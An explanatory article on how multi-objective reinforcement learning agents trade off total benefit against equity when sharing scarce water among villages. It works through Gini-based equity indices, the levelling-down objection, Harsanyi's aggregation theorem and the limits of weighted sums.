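# How a learning agent trades off moral values when it shares out a scarce resource

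## What is the conflict, and how does a learning agent meet it?

In multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), a program learns from several reward signals instead of one. Engineers use it for decisions that no single measure can settle, and a standard example is running a reservoir. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes a lake with dam gates at its outlet. Farmers downstream need the operator to store water through winter and spring and release it in the irrigation season. People on the shore need the level to stay within a certain range, because a full lake may flood their land. Storing more water for the farmers therefore raises the risk of flooding on the shore. Hydropower and navigation complicate the decision further.

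A program that shares out water, aid or health workers' time faces a conflict between moral values. The plan with the largest total benefit may leave one group with almost nothing, while equal shares may leave most people worse off than they could have been. Few people see any difficulty in wanting both a large benefit and a fair division until there is too little to go round and somebody has to give to one group and withhold from another.

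### Learning from one reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent observes the state of its environment at each step (the water level, the season, the forecast) and chooses an action, such as how far to open each gate. The environment then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. An episode is one complete run of the task, such as one irrigation year, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Many tasks give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + .... Because rainfall and other chance events change the return from one episode to the next, the agent searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return.

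Each policy has a single number, its expected return, so we can compare any two policies, and "the best policy" has a clear meaning even when it is hard to find. But the designer must first combine everything that matters into the reward. For a reservoir, as Hayes and colleagues describe the usual practice, the designer might set a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power output at each step and a negative reward for every step in which the farmers go short of water. The designer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, adjusts the rewards and penalties, and retrains it until the behaviour seems acceptable.

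### Learning from a vector of rewards

MORL keeps the parts separate. Its formal model, a multi-objective Markov decision process, has the same states, actions, probabilities and discount factor as the ordinary one, but its reward is a vector with one component for each of *d* objectives, where *d* is at least two. Rewards are added component by component, so the return is also a vector. Averaging a policy's returns over episodes gives its vector of expected returns, **V**.

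Vectors cannot always be ranked from worst to best. One vector **V** dominates another, **V**′, if it is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome dominates it, which means that no component can rise without another falling. The Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

A reservoir agent, for example, serves three villages and can learn three policies. The figures are units of benefit over one irrigation year, without discounting. For simplicity, a given policy has the same results every year.

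| Policy | Village 1 | Village 2 | Village 3 | Total | Gap between best-off and worst-off village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

All three policies are Pareto-optimal, because villages 1 and 2 do best under A, then B, then C, while village 3 does best under C, then B, then A. The totals differ because the table measures benefit, not litres. Village 3 might lie at the end of a long, leaky canal, for example, so that water sent there does less good. Moving from A to B lowers the first two villages' combined benefit by 5 units and raises village 3's by 3. Moving from B to C lowers their combined benefit by another 4 units and raises village 3's by only 1.

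Scarcity makes this conflict unavoidable. If the lake held more water than the villages could use, a single policy could give each of them all it wanted. When water is short and every village could use more, a litre sent down one canal is unavailable to the others. Better learning helps up to a point. A competent agent would discard a policy that yielded (7, 5, 3), for example, because B gives every village more. Once the agent has discarded all such policies, however, any further gain for one village means a loss for another. A more capable agent might find the Pareto front sooner, but it would still have to choose between A, B and C.

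To make that choice, the agent needs an aggregation rule, which is a function or ordering that ranks vectors of outcomes. When the rule yields a number, researchers call it a scalarisation function or a utility function. It might be a weighted sum of the outcomes, or a welfare function that gives priority to the village with the least. The Pareto front itself gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2025) calls the selection of a policy from the front "fundamentally underdetermined" when there are several moral objectives.

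If people know their rule before the agent learns and expect to keep it, the agent can learn the one policy that suits it. Otherwise, the agent can learn a set of policies, each best under some rule, and people can choose one afterwards. Hayes and colleagues recommend this second procedure for a reservoir with many stakeholders, where a local council or government would pick from the policies the agent finds. The drawback is that a Pareto front can contain infinitely many policies, especially when policies may randomise, so a council can hardly compare them all.

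### People or values

Each component of the vector in the table represents a village, but it could represent a moral value instead. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) discuss both approaches in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. In the first, each stakeholder has a component and a welfare function ranks the results. In the second, the components represent concerns such as economic benefit, personal freedom or environmental impact.

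Suppose the components in the village example are instead total benefit and equality, where equality is scored as the negative of the gap between the best-off and worst-off village. Policy A becomes (20, −9), B becomes (18, −4) and C becomes (15, 0). All three are still Pareto-optimal. Adding sustainability as a third component would require information missing from the village figures, such as how much water is left in the lake for next year.

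The same change can be a pure improvement under one construction and a moral trade-off under the other. Suppose the agent, running policy C, finds a way to raise village 1 from 5 to 9 without making the other two worse off, so that (5, 5, 5) becomes (9, 5, 5). The new outcome dominates the old one when we count by village, because no village loses. When we count by value, neither outcome dominates, because the total has risen from 15 to 19 but the gap between the best-off and worst-off villages has grown from 0 to 4.

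Villages and values also differ in symmetry. Many people would say that (10, 9, 1) and (1, 9, 10) are equally good, because it should not matter which village is which. No such argument applies to swapping the scores for total benefit and equality. The units differ too. Benefit to one village is comparable with benefit to another, at least by stipulation here, but several moral objectives typically have no common scale, as Ghasemi and Crowley point out, so a combined reward depends on the scale the designer chooses for each. The rule "raise the lowest component" protects the worst off when applied to villages, but when applied to the pairs (20, −9), (18, −4) and (15, 0), it ranks them by equality alone, only because equality was written as a negative number. An argument for using a rule on people therefore does not justify using it on values, or the reverse, without a separate defence.

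According to Vamplew and colleagues, most MORL algorithms are efficient only for a small number of objectives, and most published work uses two to four. A short list of values may fit within that limit, but a vector with one component for each affected person will soon exceed it.

The two constructions can also be combined. Vamplew and colleagues sketch a scheme in which the components of the reward vector are moral values, each stakeholder has a personal utility function over those values, and a further rule combines the stakeholders' utilities. For example, village 1 might care mostly about total benefit and village 3 about equality. The agent would have to be fair between those two opinions as well as between the two villages' water supplies. In 2024 the researchers knew of no agent that worked this way.

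### Is one number enough?

Some influential reinforcement learning researchers doubt that the vector is necessary. Under the reward hypothesis, which *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) traces to Richard Sutton, an agent's goal amounts to maximising an accumulated reward that is a single number. According to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, Sutton remarked after a 2015 talk on multi-objective learning that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton took the idea further in *Reward is Enough* (2021), arguing that maximising reward is sufficient to account for intelligence and its associated abilities. They accept that an agent may have several objectives but hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. They also prefer the scalar method because it is more general, and a solution to the general problem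 covers the special cases.

The case for keeping values separate comes largely from a group around Peter Vamplew. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observe that the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI all require decisions to take account of several factors that may conflict. In a 2024 review, the group adds that separate objectives may produce behaviour that is difficult or impossible to specify with a scalar reward. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, a direct reply to Silver and his co-authors, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reverse the argument about generality. A single reward is a vector of length one, they argue, so a method for vectors also handles scalars, but a method for scalars does not handle vectors. They add that weighted combinations can miss some Pareto-optimal solutions,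 and that no scalar can represent certain preferences, such as strict priority of one objective over another.

Part of this dispute is superficial, because anyone with a complete ranking of A, B and C can write it down as three numbers. A reader made roughly this point in a comment on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, asking whether computing a vector *V* and then applying a function *S* to it is just ordinary single-objective learning with the objective *S*(*V*). As far as the final ranking goes, it is. But ordinary algorithms use a reward at every step, and those rewards have to add up to the quantity that matters, which they do under a weighted sum but not under most other rules. Suppose two villages receive (4, 0) in the first season and (0, 4) in the second, and the rule looks only at the worse-off village. Scoring each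 season separately and adding the results gives 0, whereas scoring the whole year gives 4, because each village has received 4 by then. This is why MORL applies a non-linear rule to the accumulated return and not to the reward at each step.

A theorem by Bowling and colleagues (2023) makes the remaining disagreement more precise. According to Hamidi and Deacon's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025), the theorem shows that a scalar reward that depends only on the current step can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Two of these matter most for sharing out resources. Completeness requires any two outcomes to be comparable, which excludes someone who thinks that justice and mercy have no common measure. Independence requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed,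 in the same proportion, with a third.

A natural goal for the reservoir violates independence. The goal is the largest total benefit, provided that village 3 receives at least 4 units on average. Policy B meets this condition and A does not, so B is preferable to A. Suppose we mix each policy with C, running C in three years out of four. The mixture of A and C gives village 3 an average of 4 units, which just meets the condition, and has an average total of 16.25. The mixture of B and C also meets the condition, but its average total is only 15.75, so the preference reverses. No scalar reward maximised in expectation can reproduce this pattern, because expected reward always satisfies independence. A defender of scalar reward could argue with some force that the goal is at fault, since a good average may be little help to village 3 in the year when it receives 1 unit. Still, people set conditions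 of this form, and an agent with a single reward cannot represent them faithfully.

If the people in charge agree on a rule and the rule satisfies the axioms, the vector adds little to the choice itself. Its remaining advantages are practical, and Hayes and colleagues describe several. An engineer who tunes a scalar reward by trial and error sees only a few of the possible compromises, and in choosing the numbers makes a decision that belongs to a government or to the villagers. If the people in charge change their minds, the scalar agent must be retrained, while an agent with a stored set of policies could switch to another one. Separate objectives also make explanations more informative. A household robot with one reward could report only that avoiding a vase would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised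 the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point, and its owner could disagree with either the estimate or the priority.

The evidence that hand-tuning hurts performance is weaker. Hayes and colleagues cite two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first used one scalar reward and got acceptable results; the second tried several utility functions and found some better policies. The second study also searched more widely, so the comparison supports systematic search as much as vector rewards. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) cites Booth and colleagues (2023), who found more generally that designers can overfit a reward function to one algorithm and its settings. When the learning conditions changed, the new ranking of reward functions was largely uncorrelated with the old one.

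Using vectors has a drawback that researchers noticed late. An agent that follows a non-linear rule generally has to remember what each village has received so far, because the right action depends on it. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, point out that such an agent still needs its reward signal after training, even if it learns nothing more, whereas an ordinary agent with a fixed policy in a stable environment does not. For the reservoir, somebody would have to keep measuring the benefit in all three villages for as long as the agent controlled the gates, or train a model to estimate it.

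## How is a moral value turned into something an agent can measure?

Before an agent can learn to promote a value such as equality, somebody has to choose a quantity to stand for it, like the gap between the best-off and worst-off village in the example above. Researchers call this step grounding. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) defines a grounding as a set of rankings, one for each value. Each ranking orders the possible sequences of states and actions by how well they fit the value. If the ranking can be expressed by giving each sequence a number, the agent can use that number as a reward.

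They assume that members of a society nearly agree on what each value means, as they believe people do in medicine, and differ mainly in how much each value matters to them. This lets them learn each value's grounding, the way it is measured, from people's comparisons of outcomes. The assumption is shakier for sharing out water, because two people may care only about equality and still choose different policies if one compares villages and the other compares inhabitants. The choice of what to compare settles part of the trade-off before any aggregation rule is applied.

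### One reward for each recipient

The simplest grounding gives every recipient a component of the reward vector, as the village table does. The designer can decide later how to compare recipients, but must still choose what to count. Egalitarians disagree about whether people should have equal resources, welfare or capabilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025). Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, count resources and assume, for simplicity, that a given amount is worth the same to everyone. That assumption fails when a canal leaks. If the operator releases 6 units of water to each village and two thirds of village 3's share leaks away, the releases are equal but the benefits are (6, 6, 2).

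The designer also needs a baseline, which settles whether to count what people already had. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, count only what people gain or lose through the decision itself. Suppose village 3 already has a well that provides 8 units of benefit a year. If we count only the reservoir, C is equal at (5, 5, 5). If we count the well too, C becomes (5, 5, 13) and A becomes (10, 9, 9), so A is much more equal than C.

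### Equity as an index

A designer who wants a single component for equality needs an index, and a common choice is the Gini index. For *N* recipients who receive amounts *x*₁, ..., *x*ₙ (with *n* = *N*), it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*N* Σᵢ *x*ᵢ).

The numerator adds up the differences between all pairs of recipients, counting each pair twice. *G* is 0 when everyone has the same amount and (*N* − 1)/*N* when one recipient has everything. Equity is 1 − *G*.

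Under policy A the villages receive (10, 9, 1). The differences between pairs of villages are 1, 9 and 8, which add up to 18, or 36 when each pair is counted twice. Dividing 36 by 2 × 3 × 20 = 120 gives a Gini index of 0.30, so the equity is 0.70. Policy B has a Gini index of 16/108, or about 0.15, so its equity is 0.85. Policy C has an equity of 1.00.

The gap between the best-off and worst-off villages gave the same order, but the two measures can disagree because the Gini index is relative to the total. The gap is 1 in (2, 1, 1) and 2 in (12, 10, 10), so the first allocation is more equal by that measure. The second is more equal by the Gini index, with an equity of 0.96 compared with 0.83. Neither measure is uniquely correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Larry Temkin with the point that people can measure inequality in the same good by various standards.

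Even the scaling of an index can change which option scores highest. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained a planner to set taxes in a simulated economy. They multiplied *G* by *N*/(*N* − 1) so that equality runs from 0 to 1 however many people there are. For the three villages, this gives an equality of 0.55 for A, 0.78 for B and 1.00 for C, the same order as before. The planner's objective is equality multiplied by total income. If we replace total income with total benefit, A scores 11, B 14 and C 15, so C scores highest. With the plain index, the scores are 14, 15.3 and 15, so B scores highest.

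Like other non-linear rules, the index has to be calculated over the whole year, not for each season separately. Zheng and colleagues still give the planner a reward at every step, equal to the change in its score since the previous step. Without discounting, these changes and the starting score add up to the final score.

### Counting villages or counting people

The calculations so far treat each village as one recipient. Suppose instead that villages 1, 2 and 3 have 1,000, 900 and 100 inhabitants, and that each village divides its benefit equally among them. Under A every inhabitant of the valley now receives 0.01 units. Under C an inhabitant of village 3 receives 0.05 units, ten times as much as an inhabitant of village 1. The ranking reverses completely:

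| Policy | Equity, counting villages | Equity, counting inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.70 |

*Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues, 2024) measures how equally water is shared among people in a simulated drought. A tanker truck that holds 60,000 litres carries water from a reservoir to four villages of 25, 260, 1,000 and 1,050 people. Each move takes about an hour and ends with a delivery or a refill, and the truck may return to the reservoir only when it is empty. People use about 3.5 to 4 litres an hour when water is scarce and more when it is plentiful, at rates that differ by village. After each move, the reward is one minus the Gini index of stored water per person, calculated with one entry for each of the 2,335 inhabitants.

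The researchers compared a policy that always makes the move with the highest immediate equity with policies that learn to plan ahead. One learned policy considers only moves whose immediate equity is within 0.1 of the best available, and chooses among them to maximise average equity in the long run. Another does the same but is also penalised during training whenever equity falls below 0.7. Training took 30,000 episodes with random starting water levels. In the main test, the smallest village started with no water and the others with 200 to 300 litres per person, and the truck delivered 3 million litres in total.

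| Policy | Average equity | Falls below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best next move | 0.71 | many times |
| Learned, within 0.1 of the best next move | 0.84 | once |
| Learned, with the floor as well | 0.81 | never |

The policy that chose the best next move never visited the smallest village, which had started with nothing. The smallest positive delivery the researchers allowed was 15,000 litres, which is 600 litres per person in a village of 25 but about 14 in a village of 1,050. A visit to the smallest village would therefore have lowered equity immediately. The village would have used up the surplus within a few hours, but a policy that looks only one move ahead cannot take this into account. The policy with the floor brought water to all four villages.

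This kind of neglect barely lowers the equity score when it is calculated per inhabitant. If those 25 people have no water and the other 2,310 have equal amounts, equity per person is still 0.99, whereas equity per village would be 0.75. A designer who thinks nobody should go without water therefore needs something besides this index, however well the agent plans.

In a further test from 1,000 random starting points, the learned policies again did better over time than the one-step policy. A policy trained without the 0.1 limit, and held to it only in the test, had the best average, 0.86, and was below the 0.7 floor 3.65% of the time. The two policies trained under the limit averaged about 0.82 and were below the floor about 5.6% of the time. Training with a floor helped when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.01 without retraining. The policy trained with a floor then averaged 0.84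 and was below it 3.56% of the time, while the policies trained without one averaged less than 0.81 and were below 0.7 at least 18% of the time.

These results cover one value in a simulation with assumed consumption rates. The grounding also measures stored water, so it does not distinguish a village that has drained its tanks by irrigating heavily from one that has received little. The village that irrigates heavily therefore gets more deliveries.

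### Forbidden acts and praiseworthy acts

Some values are easier to express as rules about conduct than as a score for the result. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) define a moral value as a set of norms and an evaluation function. Each norm forbids, permits or requires an action, and the function scores actions from −1 (strongly against the value) to 1 (strongly for it). Forbidden actions must score below zero, and required actions must score zero or above. The definition includes the evaluation function because norms alone cannot represent acts, such as charity, that are good but not obligatory.

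The ethical reward is the sum of two terms. The normative term subtracts 1 for each norm the agent violates, either by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something required. The evaluative term adds the action's score if that score is positive and 0 otherwise, so an act that is blameworthy but permitted does not reduce the reward. For example, suppose an agent on its way to work finds garbage in its path. Throwing it at another agent earns −1, taking it to a bin earns 1, and pushing it aside without hitting anyone earns 0. Deciding how to prioritize this reward against the agent's goal of arriving quickly is a separate problem.

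Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises the ethical reward will break no norm and act as praiseworthily as possible, provided that some policy achieves both at once. They also set moral dilemmas aside, following Stuart Russell's argument that when there are good arguments for every option, a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. These are large assumptions for an agent that shares out something scarce. In a severe drought, it may be impossible to give every village its minimum. The penalty for breaking a norm then trades off against the reward for praiseworthy acts, and two such acts worth 1 each would outweigh a violation.

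A fixed penalty per violation also ignores how serious the violation is. Suppose a norm sets a minimum for each village, and the agent loses 1 point for each village that falls short. The choice of minimum then largely determines which policy scores best. With a minimum of 4 units, only policy A breaks the norm. With a minimum of 5, A and B break it once each and tie, although village 3 receives 1 unit under A and 4 under B. With a minimum of 6, C breaks it three times and scores worst.

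### Can equity rise when nobody gains?

Suppose the operator running policy B closes the gates to villages 1 and 2 until they receive only 4 units each. The outcome changes from (8, 6, 4) to (4, 4, 4) and equity rises from 0.85 to 1.00, though no village gets more water. Even (1, 1, 1) has an equity of 1.00. An agent rewarded only for equity would prefer either of these outcomes to B, and would have no reason to prefer C to either of them. Halving everyone's water would also leave the reward in the tanker study unchanged.

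Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Temkin credits the name to Derek Parfit, though opponents of egalitarianism had long used the argument. Persson (2008), in *Why Levelling Down could be Worse for Prioritarianism than for Egalitarianism*, summarises the objection as the claim that it is absurd for a change to be better in one way when it only makes the better off lose some of their well-being.

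*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that levelling down also occurs in machine learning, where enforcing equality between groups has led to avoidable harm for everyone involved. In their tax simulation, Zheng and colleagues found that full redistribution produced nearly perfect equality and very low productivity. Low output is not always a sign of levelling down, however. In Mi, Zhang and colleagues' *TaxAI* (2023), another tax simulator, of the methods maximising social welfare, the one with the lowest wealth inequality had about a sixth of the highest output per person. It also had the highest welfare, because households in the model value free time as well as consumption.

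Rewarding total benefit alongside equity does not always rule out levelling down. Measured by total and equity, B is (18, 0.85) and the levelled-down outcome, (4, 4, 4), is (12, 1.00), so neither dominates the other. C, at (15, 1.00), dominates the levelled-down outcome, but if C were unavailable, (4, 4, 4) could remain on the Pareto front even though no village prefers it to B.

Multiplying total benefit by equity can work better, depending on the version of the Gini index. With the plain index, the product falls whenever any village loses. With the rescaled index and three villages, the product simplifies to the middle village's benefit plus twice the worst-off village's, so the formula leaves out the best-off village. Under A, village 1 could fall from 10 units to 9 and the product would still be 11.

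Many egalitarians reply that equality is not their only value, so they can hold that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect but worse overall. Parfit (2012) thinks this reply is inadequate, because we should also reject a moral theory if it is wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse. Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* rejects the assumption behind the objection, that an outcome can be better in some respect only if it is better for somebody. Many people, for example, think it is bad when the wicked fare better than the good, even if nobody is worse off as a result.

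Others replace equality with priority, giving a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. A loss to a better-off village then never counts as an improvement. But Temkin (2003), in *Equality, priority or what?*, argues that priority is no substitute for equality, and Persson argues that levelling down could be an even greater problem for the priority view. The dispute matters less to a designer than to a philosopher because an agent acts on its overall ranking. A term that favours levelling down in one respect does no harm if the other terms always outweigh it.

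A designer can also rule out levelling down directly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests combining equality with a baseline for each group, based on what the group would have without any fairness requirement. This works when there is something to spare, but it can also prevent redistribution. If the reservoir would otherwise run policy A, guaranteeing villages 1 and 2 their 10 and 9 units would rule out both B and C, and village 3 would stay at 1 unit.

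A less restrictive safeguard is to compare policies village by village before calculating equity, and to discard any policy that another available policy dominates. This eliminates (4, 4, 4), because B gives two villages more and the third the same, but it keeps A, B and C. The agent must then record what each village receives, even if the people in charge care only about total benefit and equity.

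## What does a weighted sum of values favour, and what can it miss?

Once every village or value has a number, the simplest aggregation rule is a weighted sum. The designer multiplies each component by a fixed weight, which is zero or positive, and adds the results:

*S*(**V**) = *w*₁*V*₁ + *w*₂*V*₂ + ....

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, call the weighted sum the most common method in multi-objective learning. Its appeal is largely practical. Step-by-step rewards still add up correctly, so any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that with discounted rewards there is always an optimal policy that never randomises and depends only on the current state. This also holds for a weighted sum, so an agent that maximises one over villages does not need to remember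 what each village has received. An equity index depends on the whole year's deliveries, so using one removes part of this advantage.

The weights determine how much of one village's benefit the agent will give up for another's. Suppose villages 1 and 2 have a weight of 1 and village 3 has a weight of *w*. Moving from policy A to B takes 5 units of benefit from the first two villages and gives 3 to village 3, so it raises the weighted sum only when *w* is above 5/3. Moving from B to C takes 4 units and gives 1, so *w* must be above 4. With equal weights, the agent chooses A because a plain sum measures only total benefit.

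A higher weight on village 3 favours it whether or not it is the worst off. At *w* = 2, the outcome (10, 9, 1) scores 21 and (1, 9, 10) scores 30. The agent would keep directing water to village 3 long after it had become the richest of the three.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

The weighted sum also has a philosophical defence. The economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived it from conditions on rational choice under risk. The theorem concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions:

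- Each person's ranking of lotteries, by how good they are for that person, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, by how good the lotteries are all things considered, obeys the same axioms.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

The last condition is called ex ante Pareto because it compares people's prospects before chance settles the outcome. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists the four axioms. Two of them, completeness and independence, came up earlier with scalar rewards. Transitivity rules out circular rankings, in which A is better than B, B is better than C and C is better than A. Continuity rules out any outcome so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else. Anyone who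 satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, which means that each outcome has a number and the better lottery has the higher average.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with gifts of fruit, and the same steps work for water. Suppose there are two villages, and the outcome in which neither gets water has an overall utility of 0. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both villages get water or neither does. In another, it decides which one village gets water. Each village has a fifty-fifty chance in both lotteries, so by the Pareto condition the lotteries are equally good and have the same expected utility. Half the utility of supplying both villages therefore equals half the utility of supplying only village 1 plus half the utility of supplying only village 2. Doubling both sides shows that the utility of supplying both is the sum of the utilities of supplying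 each alone. When village 2 is certain to get nothing, the Pareto condition makes the overall ranking match village 1's own, so village 1's part of the sum is its own utility multiplied by a constant, which is its weight.

The economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics of the aggregation theorem but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. The theorem adds up utilities derived from rankings of gambles, and Sen saw no reason to equate these with well-being. In Sen's phrase, quoted in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015), the theorem yields "only linearity".

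Suppose each village regards 4 units of benefit for certain as just as good as an even chance of 16 units or none. A utility equal to the square root of the benefit fits this judgement, because √4 is halfway between 0 and √16. If the villages judge every gamble this way, their utilities add up to 7.16 under A, 7.28 under B and 6.71 under C. Harsanyi's equally weighted sum favours B, although A has the largest total benefit. On Harsanyi's reading, B contains the most well-being. On Sen's reading, the square root may reflect only the villages' caution about risk, and if the units of benefit measure how well off the villages are, A contains the most well-being. Another economist, Weymark, added that we could replace the utilities with any increasing function of them and describe the same rankings by a formula that is no longer a plain sum, in which case the linear form has no significance of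 its own.

Greaves considers the dispute largely verbal. She argues that, before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not fully determine how much better one outcome is for a person than another, so Harsanyi was free to settle this by looking at gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin give a formal reply, which starts with a traditional utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being and assumes that this ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, the utilitarian's measures of well-being must then be utilities of Harsanyi's kind, and anyone else who accepts the conditions must maximise a weighted sum of them. But no such extension exists in the square-root example, so the reply does not cover the kind of case that makes Sen's objection persuasive. Greaves, Fleurbaey and Mongin also accept that the theorem does not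 determine the weights.

The theorem is of limited help to the designer of a reservoir agent. It supports adding up the villages' utilities, which may differ from the measured benefits, and it counts against adding an equity term. Suppose one coin toss gives two villages either (10, 10) or (2, 2), and another gives them either (10, 2) or (2, 10). Each village's prospects and the expected total of 12 are the same in both lotteries, so the lotteries are equally good under the Pareto condition. A rule that rewards equity in each outcome ranks the first higher, because the villages always fare alike. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto condition. They may well be right, but then they need a different argument for the weighted sum.

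### A weight depends on its units

Suppose the designer wants an equity term anyway and scores each policy by its total benefit plus *k* times its equity. Policy A has a total of 20 and an equity of 0.70, B has 18 and 0.85, and C has 15 and 1.00. The scores for three values of *k* are:

| Policy | *k* = 10 | *k* = 15 | *k* = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **27.0** | 30.5 | 37.5 |
| B | 26.5 | **30.8** | 39.3 |
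| C | 25.0 | 30.0 | **40.0** |

The weighted sum favours A when *k* is below about 13.2, B when it is between 13.2 and 20.25, and C above that. B overtakes A at *k* = 2/0.152, where its equity gain of about 0.152 offsets the 2 units of benefit it loses. C overtakes B at *k* = 3/0.148.

A designer who regards total benefit and equity as equally important might set *k* to 1. A then scores 20.7, B 18.9 and C 16.0, so A wins. But if a colleague expresses equity in per cent, as 70, 85 and 100, and keeps *k* at 1, the scores are 90, 103 and 115. Now C wins and A comes last, even though the villages receive the same water as before. A weight of 1 means "one unit of benefit for one unit of equity", so how much importance it gives equity depends on the units.

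An engineer who knows about the change can divide *k* by 100 and restore the original choice. The change is harder to correct for when people chose the weights to express importance, without thinking about rates of exchange. A common-sense remedy is to rescale each component so that the worst available policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, but this makes the ranking depend on which policies are available. With equal weights, A and C score 1.00 each, and B, a reasonable-looking compromise, scores 1.11. Suppose the agent then discovers a policy that gives village 1 everything, with the outcome (30, 0, 0). Its total of 30 and equity of 0.33 widen both ranges. B now scores 0.98 and C still scores 1.00, so C ranks above B even though neither policy's outcome has changed.

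The difficulty remains when the agent learns the components from people. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that infers several objectives from an expert's comparisons between courses of events, where the expert may also call two of them incomparable. In this model, the expert's answers determine the sum of the objectives, but determine the conflict between them only up to an unknown scale. With two objectives and a scale of one half, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on the learned objectives have the effect of weights of 0.65 and 0.35 on the expert's real ones, even if the designer has matched each learned objective to the right real one. Only equal weights have the same effect on the learned objectives as on the real ones. Some non-linear rules avoid the dependence on units, including Nash welfare,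 which Vamplew and colleagues mention is unaffected by the scale of each component.

### A compromise that no weights choose

However carefully the designer sets the weights, some policies may remain out of reach. Suppose that only two villages need water and that the agent can achieve three outcomes, (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). All three are Pareto-optimal. Many people would choose (4, 4), which gives up 2 units of total benefit so that nobody goes without, but no weighted sum ever does:

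- With weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, not both zero, (4, 4) scores 4(*w*₁ + *w*₂), while the other outcomes score 10*w*₁ and 10*w*₂.
- The larger of those two scores is at least their average, 5(*w*₁ + *w*₂), which is more than 4(*w*₁ + *w*₂).

Tuning the weights does not help. As the designer raises village 2's weight, the agent keeps choosing (10, 0) until the weights are equal and then switches to (0, 10).

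A weighted sum scores a mixture of outcomes at the average of their separate scores, so a mixture can never score higher than the best outcome in it. The point (5, 5), halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10), is better for both villages than (4, 4). Whatever the weights, at least one of the extremes scores as high as (5, 5) or higher, and so beats (4, 4). Hayes and colleagues call the policies that are best for some set of weights the convex hull. On a graph, their outcomes are the ones a taut string would touch if we stretched it around the outer edge. The string does not touch an outcome in a dent of the Pareto front, so no set of weights makes that outcome the best. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) illustrates this with a plot in which several policies are Pareto-optimal but lie inside the hull.

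Some values of *k* select policy B, but only by a small margin. B has a total of 18 and an equity of 0.85, just above the 0.82 that the straight line between A and C gives for that total. If B had produced (9, 6, 3) instead of (8, 6, 4), its total would still have been 18 but its equity would have been 0.78. It would then have needed *k* above 25.7 to beat A and below 13.5 to beat C, so no value of *k* would have selected it. A designer who tried every *k* would have seen only A and C and might have concluded that no compromise existed.

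### What changes when the agent may randomise

The argument so far assumes that the agent has to settle on one of the listed outcomes. If it can toss a coin at the start of each year and then aim for (10, 0) or (0, 10), the average outcome is (5, 5). This dominates (4, 4), so on average returns (4, 4) is no longer Pareto-optimal and the weights have missed nothing. (Whether an even chance of water makes up for a year without any is a separate matter.)

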